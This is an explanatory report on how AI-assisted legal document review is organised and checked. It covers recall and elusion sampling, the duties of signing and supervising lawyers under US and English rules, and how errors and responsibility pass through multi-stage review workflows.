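# Human oversight and accountability in AI-assisted legal document review

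## How AI-assisted document review is organised

Document review means sorting documents by relevance, privilege and confidentiality for a lawsuit, an investigation or a transaction. In civil litigation it forms part of discovery (disclosure in England), the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. A document is responsive if it falls within the other side's request or a court order. It is privileged if the law protects it from disclosure, usually because it is a confidential communication between lawyer and client or was prepared for litigation.

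Document review is slow and expensive. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) cites a Kansas case in which handling 322,524 electronic documents cost about $792,000, and a 2012 RAND survey that attributed roughly 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents to review. To save time and money, lawyers began in the mid-2000s to use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software predicts how documents should be classified. Some now use large language models for the same job. With either method, lawyers read fewer of the documents, and it becomes harder to say who could have caught a given mistake and who is accountable for it.

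### One email, from mailbox to production

Suppose customers sue a manufacturer over its prices. Two years earlier its sales director emailed a colleague about a competitor's price list, copied in a company lawyer and attached a spreadsheet.

The company's lawyers first choose the custodians, the employees whose files they will search, and technicians copy those files into a review platform. *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a federal case in California that produced one of the first orders on generative AI review, had 19 custodians, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR*. No one needs to read the files at this stage. The lawyers can still add custodians, and their opponents can press them to, but an email may never enter the review if neither its sender nor its recipient is a custodian.

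Next, the lawyers may run search terms over the collection and keep only the documents that match. DLA Piper (2026) reports that LinkedIn applied 25 search strings before using AI on any of the documents. This step is optional. WilmerHale's *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology Assisted Review* (2026) treats searching first, running the software across a broader population and combining the two as legitimate choices. A keyword list is a crude filter, and if the sales director referred to the competitor by a nickname, the email is excluded before anyone reads it. Lawyers can revise the terms, but only if they suspect a gap. In a 1985 experiment that Ahmadia and colleagues recount, experienced practitioners believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the responsive documents, when they had found about 20%.

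If the email is kept, the review software processes its text and assigns a score or a label. The spreadsheet may need to be handled differently, since some tools cannot process Excel, image or audio files. Quinn Emanuel's *The Evolving Landscape of AI in Defensive Document Discovery* (2026) advises lawyers to identify such files early and review them separately. The people who train or instruct the software, and those who set the score above which a document counts as responsive, control how the email is labelled at this stage. Their decisions apply to thousands of documents at once, and they usually make them without opening this email.

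In many workflows, human first-level review comes next. Relativity, which makes a widely used review platform, describes the routine in its guide *Reviewing and producing documents*. A reviewer checks out a batch, reads each document with the search terms and the names of known lawyers highlighted, and follows a written protocol to code it for responsiveness, confidentiality, privilege and issues in the case. The reviewer can ask a manager questions, and the whole team can see the answers. *AI and the evolution of document review and production* (McQuillen and McCann, 2026) estimates that reviewers get through perhaps 40 to 70 documents an hour, or about one a minute. Reviewers are often contract lawyers. Whether they see the AI's label and can overrule it depends on how the team has configured the review.

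Senior lawyers then re-review part of the work. In Relativity's template, they use random samples and privilege search terms to choose which documents to check. They can overturn the first coding and tell the reviewer why. Ahmadia and colleagues put common re-review rates at 5% to 15%, so most first-level decisions get no second review.

Our email has a lawyer's name on it, which should send it to privilege review. Copying in a lawyer does not make a message privileged, so someone with legal judgment has to decide whether to withhold, redact or release it. Under Relativity's guide, the team pulls privileged documents out of the production together with their "family", here the spreadsheet, and passes them to a separate workflow for final analysis and logging. The lawyers there can reverse an earlier privilege call, but only on documents that have been flagged. If the sales director had pasted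 the lawyer's advice into a message without naming her, a keyword screen could have missed it.

The team checks quality throughout these stages and again before release. It looks for contradictory coding, such as an email marked privileged whose attachment is marked for production, and corrects it. Many teams also have people check a random sample of documents, called a validation sample, to estimate the error rate of the whole review. The last step is production, in which the platform stamps each page with an identifying number and any confidentiality marking, and the team exports the files, encrypts them and sends them to the other side. After that, the producing lawyers can no longer correct a mistake just by changing a document's code.

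### Learning from examples and following instructions

Traditional technology-assisted review (TAR) starts from documents that people have coded. In the two-stage version, TAR 1, lawyers mark a training set as responsive or not, and the software fits a statistical model to the language associated with each label. Lawyers also code a control set, a random sample withheld from training, and compare their decisions with the model's predictions. They add training documents until more training no longer improves the predictions, then freeze the model and apply it to the remaining documents.

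In TAR 2, or continuous learning, the model learns from reviewers' coding decisions from the start of the review to the end. Each decision updates the model, which moves the documents most likely to be responsive to the front of the queue, so correcting a mistake also changes what other reviewers read next. The team stops when the queue yields very few responsive documents, then samples the remaining documents.

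Generative AI review replaces the coded examples with a prompt, a set of written instructions similar to the protocol a firm would give human reviewers. *TAR 1 Reference Model* (Emory, Pickens and Louis, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that asks for a yes or no on whether a sentence about a farmer putting out bales for "the bovines" contains information about cows. The model needs no labelled examples to connect the two words. However, it can generate any text, so the software needs a rule for answers that are neither yes nor no. It can send those documents to a person or discard them as not responsive, which is cheaper.

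Emory and colleagues, who work at a consultancy, argue that prompt-based review follows the same steps as TAR 1 with different technology: define the scope, code a control set, improve the model, classify the collection, and optionally validate. They observe that a machine given coded examples learns from people, whereas a person writing prompts studies the machine's errors and learns to write better instructions. This gives the prompt writer considerable influence, and Quinn Emanuel recommends that a senior lawyer who knows the case take responsibility for the prompt and sign off on the test results before anyone applies it at scale.

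Generative review also changes when people influence the process. Quinn Emanuel warns that the review is no longer iterative once the prompt has run across the collection. Lawyers can still rewrite the prompt and run it again if the samples look bad, but Emory and colleagues note that generative systems may charge for every document each time. A late correction can therefore add a charge that it would not add under continuous learning.

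Relativity aiR, the tool LinkedIn used, gives reviewers a recommendation for each document, with a rationale and citations to the text. It also notes assumptions or further facts that could reverse the prediction (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026, *When the AI Is the Reviewer*). The rationales are useful for finding which line of a prompt went wrong, but they are weak evidence that a label is right, because the model generates them in the same way as it generates the label. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, concede that such explanations may not reflect the model's actual processing and may lead reviewers to rely too much on the model.

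### Ranking, suggesting and deciding

Legal teams can use the same score in different ways. McQuillen and McCann, of the Australian firm MinterEllison, describe generative AI as a way to rank documents. The model scores every document, and lawyers read the most promising ones first. In other reviews, the AI suggests a label, and a person opens the document and accepts or rejects it. Sometimes the AI makes the final decision. LinkedIn disclosed that its tool was "being used to make final responsiveness calls", with people checking samples from each category. The plaintiffs did not contest that use, and the court did not rule on it.

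As recently as January 2026, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* predicted that most corporate litigants would hold back from relying on generative AI in this way. Berman and colleagues present the LinkedIn workflow as a departure from TAR, which they describe as assuming that a lawyer judges whatever the software surfaces, but lawyers were letting software decide responsiveness before language models came along. In *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) point to a model agreement of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division that assumes no human review of the software's responsiveness decisions once training ends.

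Once the team stops reading, the ranking also determines the outcome for every document below the cut-off, which in effect receives a final "not responsive" without any person considering it individually. A firm can truthfully report that lawyers read everything it produced, even if software alone excluded most of what it did not produce.

### Measuring what the review missed

Three measures describe how well a review has sorted a collection. For example, suppose a collection contains 10,000 documents, of which 200 are responsive. The review marks 150 documents as responsive, 120 of them correctly. It discards the other 9,850, including 80 that are responsive.

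- Recall = responsive documents found ÷ all responsive documents = 120 ÷ 200 = 60%
- Precision = responsive documents found ÷ all documents marked responsive = 120 ÷ 150 = 80%
- Elusion = responsive documents discarded ÷ all documents discarded = 80 ÷ 9,850 = about 0.8%

Low recall hurts the side that asked for the documents. Low precision means extra work for the producing side, and possibly the release of sensitive material that nobody had asked for. Elusion is the easiest figure to misread. This review missed two in every five responsive documents even though its elusion rate was only 0.8%, because the discard pile is so large that a tiny fraction of it can contain a large share of the responsive documents.

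In a real case, nobody knows the total number of responsive documents, so the team has to estimate recall from samples, and the estimates can be imprecise. Ahmadia and colleagues work through an example with 500,000 documents, about 2% of them responsive. Checkers read 1,500 of the 491,500 discarded documents and find ten responsive ones. The best estimate of recall is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 83%, so the lawyers cannot tell whether the review found most of the responsive documents or less than half.

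### Three ways of dividing the work

Teams limit and divide this work in three ways that matter for human control, described here as access restriction, segregated review stages and one-way workflows. Practitioners use other names, such as ethical walls, blind coding, taint teams, two-phase review and culling, and one name can cover more than one arrangement.

An access restriction is a rule or technical control that limits which people or tools may see particular documents, codings or AI outputs. For example, a company might let its outside lawyers, but not the contract reviewers, open a folder of trade secrets. Access restrictions are usually meant to protect confidentiality, but they also prevent people without access from noticing problems in the restricted material.

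A segregated review stage is a step done by people or software kept apart from those who do the other steps. Its main purpose is to keep judgments independent. Emory and colleagues insist that the person who writes the prompt must not code the control set or learn what is in it. Otherwise the writer could tune the prompt to the test documents, and the test would overstate the prompt's performance. This separation also relies on restricting access, and they admit that it may be impractical for some case teams.

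Ahmadia and colleagues apply similar logic to validation. Their checkers first code the sample without knowing how the review classified each document. They then see where they disagreed with the review and may change their decisions, and the team logs every change. This second pass seems sensible because the checker may be the one who is mistaken, but seeing the original label could also sway the checker. The log at least lets others see how often checkers changed their decisions.

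In a one-way workflow, documents or decisions pass to the next stage and do not normally return. Once the team has cleared, stamped and exported an email, it does not go back to the first-level queue. This is meant to ensure that nothing leaves before the checks are done and that everyone can establish later exactly what went out. Teams do reopen training or lower a cut-off when validation goes badly, but they need a signal that something is wrong, and a one-way workflow may prevent the people best placed to give that signal from doing so. For example, a privilege lawyer who notices that the search terms have missed a whole topic cannot get them corrected without a way to report the problem to whoever wrote them.

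### Oversight and accountability

Oversight is a person's ability to understand, check and change what the review does. Accountability is the duty of a person or body to explain the result and bear the consequences if it is wrong. The two often belong to different people. A contract reviewer who opens a sales director's email can understand it and change its coding, but does not sign the response that goes to the other side. In US federal litigation, the lawyer who signs that response certifies that it is consistent with the rules and not unreasonable, but may never have seen the email.

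Suppose the AI wrongly labels the email "not responsive" in a review the size of Ahmadia and colleagues' example. If reviewers check 1,500 of the 491,500 discarded documents, the chance that anyone reads it is about one in 330. The signing lawyer may have had a good deal of control over the review's overall error rate, through the prompt, the cut-off and the sample size, but had practically none over this email. How serious that is depends on whether the lawyer has to answer for the soundness of the process or for what happens to the particular document.

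## What legal and professional rules say about who answers

In US federal courts, the lawyer who signs a discovery response is responsible mainly for the process behind it. Professional rules add duties of competence, confidentiality and supervision, which several people on the same review may owe at once. England divides responsibility differently and has the client sign for the disclosure. Most of these rules depend on whether a person acted reasonably, and none requires anyone to guarantee that every document was labeled correctly.

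### What the signature certifies

Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer on the case to sign each response to a discovery request. By signing, the lawyer certifies that, to the best of her knowledge "formed after a reasonable inquiry", the response complies with the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable or unduly burdensome. The standard is stricter for the initial disclosures that each side makes without being asked, such as the names of its witnesses. The lawyer must certify that these are "complete and correct", which the rule does not require for responses to document requests.

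Under the 1983 committee note to Rule 26(g), courts should judge a lawyer's inquiry objectively, by whether the investigation and conclusions were reasonable under the circumstances. The lawyer may rely on the client's assertions and on communications with other lawyers in the case, as long as that reliance is appropriate. By signing a response to a document request, she vouches that she made a reasonable effort to see that the client handed over every responsive document available to it.

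The signer does not have to read every document, but she must know enough about the review to judge whether she can rely on it. If she never asked what recall the review achieved, or whether anyone had measured it, she will struggle to show that she made a reasonable inquiry. Using software does not in itself count against her. The 2015 committee note, reproduced in EDRM's *Rule 26*, encourages courts and parties to consider computer-based searching as reliable methods become available.

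The certification is judged as of the day the lawyer signs it. If the client later learns that the response was materially incomplete, Rule 26(e) requires the client to correct it in a timely manner. If a certification violates Rule 26(g) without substantial justification, the court must sanction the signer, the client or both. Rule 26(g) provides no sanction against the contract reviewer who miscoded the documents or the company that supplied the software.

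### Getting a privileged email back

Suppose the review makes the opposite mistake. The manufacturer's sales director pasted the company lawyer's advice into an email without naming her. The AI labels the email responsive, the privilege screen finds no lawyer's name, and a contract reviewer accepts the result, so the team sends it to the customers' lawyers.

Rule 26(g) is little help here because it mainly protects the side that requested documents, and that side has received a document it should not have. The manufacturer's first concern is whether it has waived privilege, which would mean it can no longer keep the advice out of the case.

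Under Rule 26(b)(5)(B), the manufacturer can limit further damage by notifying the other side of its privilege claim and the basis for it. The customers' lawyers must then promptly return, sequester or destroy the email and take reasonable steps to retrieve any copies they passed on. They may not use the email until the claim is resolved, but they can give it to the court under seal and ask for a ruling. This procedure does not settle whether the privilege survived.

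Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), privilege survives an inadvertent disclosure if the holder had taken reasonable steps to prevent it and then acted promptly and reasonably to put the mistake right. The client's privilege can therefore depend on the quality of a review that the client did not run. Under the rule's explanatory note, a party that screens for privilege with advanced analytical software may have taken reasonable steps, depending on the circumstances. The manufacturer would be in a stronger position if its lawyers could show that they had tested the screen on emails that repeat legal advice without naming a lawyer. If they had only searched for lawyers' names, the customers could argue that this sort of failure was predictable.

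Rule 502(d) offers firmer protection. It lets a federal court order that disclosure in a pending case does not waive privilege in that case or in other federal and state proceedings. Rule 26(f) directs the parties, when they plan discovery, to consider whether to ask for an order that includes any agreement they have reached on late privilege claims. If the order is worded broadly enough, the manufacturer can recover the email without proving that its review was careful, although the customers' lawyers will still know any advice they have already read. This protection helps the client, but it also removes an occasion for a court to examine the review.

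### Who answers for the email

The professional duties come mostly from the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. States adopt their own versions of the rules, so the details vary, and the states, not the ABA, discipline lawyers who break them.

If the contract reviewer is a lawyer, she personally owes the client competence under Rule 1.1 and confidentiality under Rule 1.6. Rule 1.6 requires reasonable efforts to prevent inadvertent disclosure, so misjudging one difficult email does not necessarily violate it. Rule 5.2 protects a junior lawyer who follows a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question, such as how to code business emails that paraphrase legal advice. A reviewer with no law licence is outside the disciplinary system and answers to whoever hired her.

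The supervising lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the people she directs act in line with the professional rules. Rule 5.1 covers the lawyers she supervises, and Rule 5.3 covers non-lawyer help. Another person's misconduct counts as her own only if she ordered or ratified it, or knew about it in time to avoid or limit the harm and did nothing.

The supervisor's knowledge therefore matters, and the design of the workflow affects what she can know. Suppose the people checking quality notice that the privilege screen misses pasted advice, but have no way to tell her. She cannot have ignored a warning she never received, but she may still have failed in her duty to supervise if she set up the review with no way for them to report such problems.

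The firm's partners and managers have a broader duty to put measures in place that give reasonable assurance of compliance. In a large review, this duty may be the most relevant one when something goes wrong, because a document may be mislabeled as a result of a low-cost privilege screen, a rushed timetable and an untested prompt, even though no individual coded carelessly. Most states discipline individual lawyers, although New York's version of Rule 5.1 also imposes duties on the law firm itself.

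The lawyer who signed the response owes the same duties of competence and confidentiality as the others. She must often also send the notice, explain the mistake to the court and tell the client. Under Rule 4.4(b), if one of the customers' lawyers knows, or reasonably should know, that the manufacturer sent the email by accident, that lawyer must promptly notify the sender. A firm may learn of its error this way because its opponents are the first people to read the email closely.

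The client suffers most if privilege is lost. It can sue its lawyers for negligence, but it would have to prove their lack of care and its loss, and damages would not make the disclosed information secret again.

Professional conduct rules apply to software vendors only indirectly, through the lawyers who must supervise the outside help they use. In 2012 the ABA changed "non-lawyer assistants" to "non-lawyer assistance" in the title of Rule 5.3. The rule's comments give the example of hiring a document management company to build a database for a complex case, which is close to what review vendors do now.

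### What lawyers can delegate or shift by contract

Lawyers can delegate nearly all the tasks in a document review, from coding documents to designing the validation sample. But the signing lawyer cannot delegate her certification, and the lawyers on the case cannot delegate their duties of competence and confidentiality. A supervisor who appoints a review manager must still supervise that manager.

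If the software does not perform as promised, a vendor contract may let the firm or client recover some of what it spent retrieving a disclosed email and litigating over privilege, usually up to a cap. The lawyer still owes the client the duty of confidentiality. Lawyers also have limited room to shift the risk to clients, because Model Rule 1.8(h) bars a lawyer from limiting malpractice liability to a client in advance unless the client has independent legal representation in making that agreement.

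The contract can still make the professional duties easier to meet by requiring the vendor to give notice before changing the model, keep logs of which version labelled which documents, and let the firm run its own tests. Without such terms, the lawyer may have to explain a mistake using records that only the vendor holds.

### What bar bodies have added for AI

The ABA applied its rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) sets out the opinion's main requirements. Lawyers must reasonably understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations", and may draw on other people's expertise to do so. They must also verify its output, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. They may check less where earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

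The opinion gives an example close to document review. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts does not necessarily have to read them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set and found them accurate. The smaller set serves as a validation sample, which can allow lawyers to leave most documents unread. It is less clear how similar the test documents must be to the rest. Williams describes a lawyer who has used a tool on short documents and then applies it to long ones, where it may fail in ways she has never seen. Models can also change between tests under the same name.

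State bodies have since issued more guidance. *Do Androids Dream of Billable Hours?* (Leong, 2026) finds broad agreement that the existing professional rules apply fully to AI and that partners must oversee AI tools as rigorously as they oversee non-lawyer help. West Virginia is stricter than most states and requires a client's written informed consent before a lawyer enters confidential data into a generative AI tool.

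California's 2026 guidance extends the duty of competence to agentic systems, which can take actions as well as generate text. Leong concludes that such systems need restricted permissions, logs, a way to shut them off, and human approval before they file or send anything. In document review, if an agent could both clear an email for production and export it, no person would have a final chance to stop a mistake.

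New York's court system adopted a policy on AI, Part 161, in March 2026, effective in June. The policy includes a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Under that rule, anyone who files a document prepared with AI must carefully review it and ensure that it contains no fabricated material, and their signature certifies that they reviewed it. Document productions normally go to the other side, not the court, so the rule would more naturally cover a brief defending an AI-assisted document review than the document review itself.

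### The client's signature in England

Under Practice Direction 57AD, which governs disclosure in the Business and Property Courts of England and Wales, the party giving disclosure must sign a certificate that it has complied with its duties. If the party is a company, someone with authority to sign on its behalf does so. Anyone who signs a false certificate without an honest belief in its truth risks proceedings for contempt of court.

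This makes the client visibly accountable, but the executive who signs may know less about the software than the outside lawyers do. In practice, she relies on their account of the review. The lawyers have their own duties, including advising the client on its obligations and satisfying themselves that any privilege claim is properly made.

That last duty would not cover the sales director's email, because nobody claimed privilege over it. Once the email has gone out by mistake, the other side may use it only with the court's permission. Recipients who have reason to suspect a mistake should stop reading and notify the sender. As in the United States, much of this protection depends on the opponent being honest and alert.

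In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that relies heavily on a language model to help businesses recover small debts. The SRA said that named solicitors remained accountable for the system's output.

### Mazur and unauthorised staff

Delegation raises a further problem in England, because doing some legal work without authorisation is a crime. According to CILEx Regulation's *Revised Interim CRL guidance*, the Legal Services Act 2007 defines the "conduct of litigation" as issuing proceedings, commencing, prosecuting and defending them, and performing "ancillary functions" such as entering appearances. An unauthorised person who conducts litigation commits an offence under section 14.

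The leading case on delegation is the Court of Appeal's *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others* (2026). As Taylor Wessing (2026) recounts, it began as a claim for unpaid legal fees. Peter Middleton, who had no practising certificate, signed the particulars of claim for the solicitors bringing the case. In 2025 the High Court held that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor in conducting litigation, but could not conduct it themselves, even under a solicitor's supervision. This alarmed firms that had relied on such staff for years.

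The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX), whose members include many of those staff, appealed and won on 31 March 2026. In *Mazur & others v CILEX & others*, Miller and Nelson (2026), who acted for CILEX, quote the court's reasoning. The "conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, while to "carry on" that conduct means to direct, control and take responsibility for them. An unauthorised person may therefore perform any of the tasks on behalf of an authorised person, who remains responsible and must arrange proper supervision.

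The court held that the level of supervision required depends on the work. Some work needs approval before anyone acts on it, but for routine work, regular meetings and checking a sample of the person's work may be enough. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, initially argued that an authorised person must approve every step in advance, but dropped that position during the appeal.

According to Local Government Lawyer, Lady Justice Andrews also warned that an unauthorised person commits an offence if they are not in truth acting for the authorised one. A solicitor's name on the file is therefore not enough if the solicitor has no real control.

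CILEX's chief executive, Coupland, reports in *Mazur* (2026) that there will be no further appeal. The details of supervision are now up to the regulators. In its *Response to Mazur v CILEX judgment* (2026), the SRA promised to review its guidance. The Law Society published a new practice note on 13 April.

It is unclear how much document review the offence covers. LexisNexis' *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2026) notes that the court left the meaning of "conduct of litigation" open. Under the earlier cases, it matters whether a person takes responsibility for the work or performs a mechanical or administrative task. First-level coding under a detailed protocol looks more mechanical than deciding whether to withhold a document as privileged.

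Middleton was a person, so applying *Mazur* to software is an inference. Macfarlanes' *Human-in-the-loop* similarly likens AI to a junior team member whose work experienced lawyers must review. If the comparison holds, a solicitor could supervise AI document coding by checking a sample and still be responsible for the result.

A paralegal who is unsure can ask a question, and her mistakes may be scattered, but a badly instructed model can make the same mistake on every email that shares some feature. Sampling the model's work as one would a colleague's could therefore miss errors concentrated in one kind of email. The supervisor would do better to look for types of document that the model handles badly, such as legal advice that doesn't name a lawyer.

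### Whether lawyers have the evidence to comply

Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, examined the state's rules and guidance on AI. They require lawyers to understand a tool, verify its output in proportion to the risk, and certify that they have reviewed it. To do this sensibly, a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails at the task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Williams argues that for most legal work there isn't adequate evidence on these points, and notes that the New York State Bar Association acknowledges the lack of independent studies and benchmarks.

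In his account, institutions fill the gap by prescribing training, checklists, pilot projects and human review, and then treat completion of these steps as if it established that the tool was reliable. A reviewer can catch an invented citation by looking it up, but to find an important authority that the AI left out, she would have to repeat the research, because nothing in the draft points to what is missing. A certificate can therefore be truthful about the review and still give the court very little evidence of whether the review worked.

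Williams treats e-discovery as the exception because traditional TAR sorts a fixed set of documents, people can establish the correct labels for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself an error rate. Lawyers can also find omissions by sampling the discarded documents, which they cannot do with a draft brief. Researchers and lawyers developed these measurements together, and courts have accepted TAR on that basis for more than a decade.

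Williams's contrast between TAR and generative AI concerns generated documents. In generative AI review, the main output is a label, which lawyers can test the same way they test TAR's labels. But checking a sample of labels does not show that the descriptions the model drafts for a privilege log are accurate.

The exception is also weaker for privilege than for responsiveness. Suppose a production of 100,000 documents contains 50 privileged emails that everyone missed. A random sample of 1,500 would contain none of them about 47% of the time. A sample with no privileged documents would show only, at 95% confidence, that the production contains no more than about 200. A low error rate also matters little if one of the missed emails contains the company's legal strategy. Lawyers can improve their chances of finding such emails by also searching where privileged material is likely to be, but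 the results of a targeted search don't estimate the error rate of the whole production.

Lawyers can reply to Williams that the rules have never required certainty. Rule 26(g) requires a reasonable inquiry, Rule 502(b) reasonable steps, and the supervision rules reasonable efforts. The 1983 committee expected signers to rely on clients and colleagues whose error rates nobody had measured. Williams agrees that a lawyer may verify what she can, accept some risk on the rest and certify, although she may still be liable if something goes wrong.

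Lawyers can comply without perfect evidence, but a judge may still have to decide whether a particular amount of checking was reasonable. If nobody knows how often a tool fails, the judge has little to compare the lawyer's conduct with except what other lawyers do, which may be the same untested routine. For responsiveness, though, the lawyers on the case can measure how often the tool fails by reading a sample of the documents themselves. It would be hard to call their inquiry reasonable if they relied on the AI's labels without reading a sample.

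## How errors and responsibility pass through separate stages in theory

Lawyers can test a review by reading a sample of its results. But when a review has several stages, each stage discards its own set of documents, and a sample from one set gives no information about mistakes in another. It can also be hard to say who is responsible for a mistake, because each person may have done a reasonable job on the documents that reached them.

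### Two filters in a row

Suppose the manufacturer collects 1,000,000 documents, of which 100,000 are responsive. Its lawyers run search terms, then use AI to classify the documents that match.

| | Documents in | Responsive documents in | Documents kept | Responsive documents kept | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search terms | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 | 80% |
| AI | 300,000 | 80,000 | 90,000 | 72,000 | 90% |
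| Whole process | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 72,000 | 72% |

The AI vendor can truthfully report 90% recall, since the software found 72,000 of the 80,000 responsive documents it received. But the customers' lawyers asked for all 100,000, and the whole process found only 72% of them, the product of the two stages' recall (80% × 90%). Even a perfect AI could not raise overall recall above 80%, because the other 20,000 responsive documents never reached the software.

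As in the earlier example, elusion makes the loss look small, because the 28,000 responsive documents lost are only 3.1% of the 910,000 discarded. It can also mislead about which stage loses more responsive documents. Elusion is 2.9% for the search terms and 3.8% for the AI, yet the search terms lose two and a half times as many responsive documents because they discard far more documents overall.

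Adding human reviewers lowers recall again. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) give the example of search terms with 70% recall, software with 80% and manual review with 75%, which together find 42% of the responsive documents. They conclude that lawyers should avoid running search terms before TAR, since TAR already spares people from reading most of the irrelevant material. They have a stake in this argument because they hold trademarks and patents on a form of continuous learning. In an earlier chapter, *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (2020), they acknowledge that a team may have to search first if it can't otherwise get documents out of cloud storage or if loading everything would cost too much, and they suggest using very broad terms in that case.

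The multiplication is exact only if each recall figure is measured on the responsive documents that reached that stage. Multiplying typical figures from separate studies is less reliable. For example, if the AI would have missed many of the same documents as the search terms, running both loses fewer documents than the product of their usual recall rates implies.

### Which pile the sample comes from

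If the manufacturer's lawyers sample only the 210,000 documents the AI discarded, they will correctly estimate the AI's recall at about 90%. A larger sample would make that estimate more precise but would still contain none of the 20,000 responsive documents that the search terms removed.

Human reviewers can cause the same problem. The "Elusion Only" test in Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* samples uncoded documents below the cut-off, so it can't detect responsive documents that a reviewer read and wrongly rejected. Relativity recommends another version, which samples from all documents regardless of their coding.

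ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by an e-discovery consultant who has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, illustrates how large the difference can be. In its example, reviewers mark 250,000 documents responsive, reject 750,000 and leave 4,000,000 unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 are responsive, which gives a recall of 76%. But samples of the other two groups show that 25,000 of the documents marked responsive are not, and that 300,000 of the rejected documents are responsive. Recall is 37% once these errors are counted. The example assumes that reviewers were wrong about 40% of the documents they rejected, which is extreme, but a lower error rate would still inflate the estimate.

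Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a similar gap in a June 2026 test by the law firm Redgrave. A 24-person team reviewed 45,004 documents using continuous learning. The standard check of the discard pile put recall at 100%, but an expert's reading of a random sample from the whole collection put it at 64%. The sample contained only 73 responsive documents, so the 64% figure is approximate, but chance would not explain such a large difference. Reviewers had rejected responsive documents, and the software had then learned from those mistakes.

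As a remedy, Grossman and Cormack propose sampling every pile. They suggest 400 documents from the production, 400 that reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded, plus another 1,600 that search terms excluded, if the team used them. In the manufacturer's case, a sample of 1,600 documents excluded by the search terms would contain about 46 responsive ones. The lawyers could then estimate, at 95% confidence, that the terms had lost between about 14,000 and 26,000 responsive documents. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the search terms need work. Some courts now order samples of this kind.

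Lawyers can also go wrong by using one sample both to decide when to stop and to report the result. In continuous learning, a team may check its estimated recall after each batch and stop the first time it reaches the target. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show that this stops the review too early on average, because the team tests repeatedly and accepts the first favourable result. In their simplest example, a team aiming for 50% recall with ten responsive documents in its sample would achieve about 45% on average. With 100 such documents, the shortfall is only half a percentage point. Their simplest correction requires the team to find at most one more responsive document from the sample before stopping.

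### Whether the missing documents matter

Producing parties object that the number of missing documents is a poor measure of the harm. EDRM's *FOMO and eDiscovery* (2019) argues from their perspective that a well-trained model with 80% recall is very unlikely to miss any important facts. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) also goes beyond the document count and considers how likely it is that significant information remains after an imperfect search.

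The argument is strong when several documents record the same fact and the review misses documents at random. If the manufacturer's review misses 28% of responsive documents at random, the chance that it misses all five emails about one price agreement is 0.28⁵, or about 0.2%. If only one email mentions the agreement, the chance is 28%. But search terms don't miss documents at random. If all five emails refer to the competitor by a nickname that isn't among the search terms, the review misses all five.

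The law firm Sidley describes a dispute in an Illinois federal court in which one side sampled almost 2,400 documents from a discard pile of about 660,000 and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. A further search turned up 28 more, none of which was in the sample. The court-appointed special master overseeing discovery warned that the elusion rate might be misleading because the pile contained so many irrelevant documents. The 28 documents were consistent with the estimate, which already implied that about 530 relevant documents remained, but locating them required a targeted search.

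### Catching privileged documents

Adding a relevance filter can lower recall, because the other side receives a responsive document only if every filter keeps it. Extra privilege checks can instead prevent mistakes, since a privileged document is disclosed only if all of them miss it.

Suppose the AI flags 5,000 of the manufacturer's 90,000 documents for privilege review, and 100 of the 85,000 it leaves unflagged are privileged. As with the 50 missed emails in the earlier example, a random sample may contain none of them. The chance of this is about 17% for a sample of 1,500 unflagged documents. e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) describes how lawyers use such samples as an "accept-on-zero" test, in which the review passes if the sample contains no errors. Here, a pass would show with 95% confidence only that at most about 0.2% of the unflagged documents, or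 some 170, are privileged. The team would have to read about 2,500 unflagged documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one privileged document.

A second privilege screen could help more than a larger sample. Suppose the AI misses 100 privileged documents, and the second screen normally catches 80% of such documents. If its mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, it should find about 80 of the 100. But if both rely mainly on lawyers' names, it might find only ten. The lawyers therefore need to know how well the second screen works on documents the AI misses, and they can't infer this from its overall accuracy.

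### What a return path would change

A privilege lawyer reading the 5,000 flagged emails may notice that several repeat the company lawyer's advice without naming her. In a one-way workflow, she codes those emails correctly but doesn't affect the other 85,000. If she can report the pattern to whoever wrote the AI's instructions, that person can revise and rerun them. If the new version catches 60 of the 100 privileged documents, 40 will remain.

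A return path can also recover responsive documents. Suppose a reviewer spots the competitor's nickname, and adding it to the search terms brings back 10,000 of the 20,000 responsive documents that the original terms excluded. If the AI again finds 90%, the review gains 9,000 documents and overall recall rises from 72% to 81%, slightly above the 80% that a perfect AI could have achieved with the original terms.

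Going back takes time and money, and the team has to validate the revised process again. Deadlines can also make it harder. In the Illinois case, which FindLaw identifies as a dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL, Deal Genius refused to search the discard pile further, arguing in part that O2COOL had missed a seven-day deadline for raising problems with the sample. A short deadline lets the case move on, but a party may not recognise a gap until it has read the documents and compared them with other evidence.

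### Independent checks and missing context

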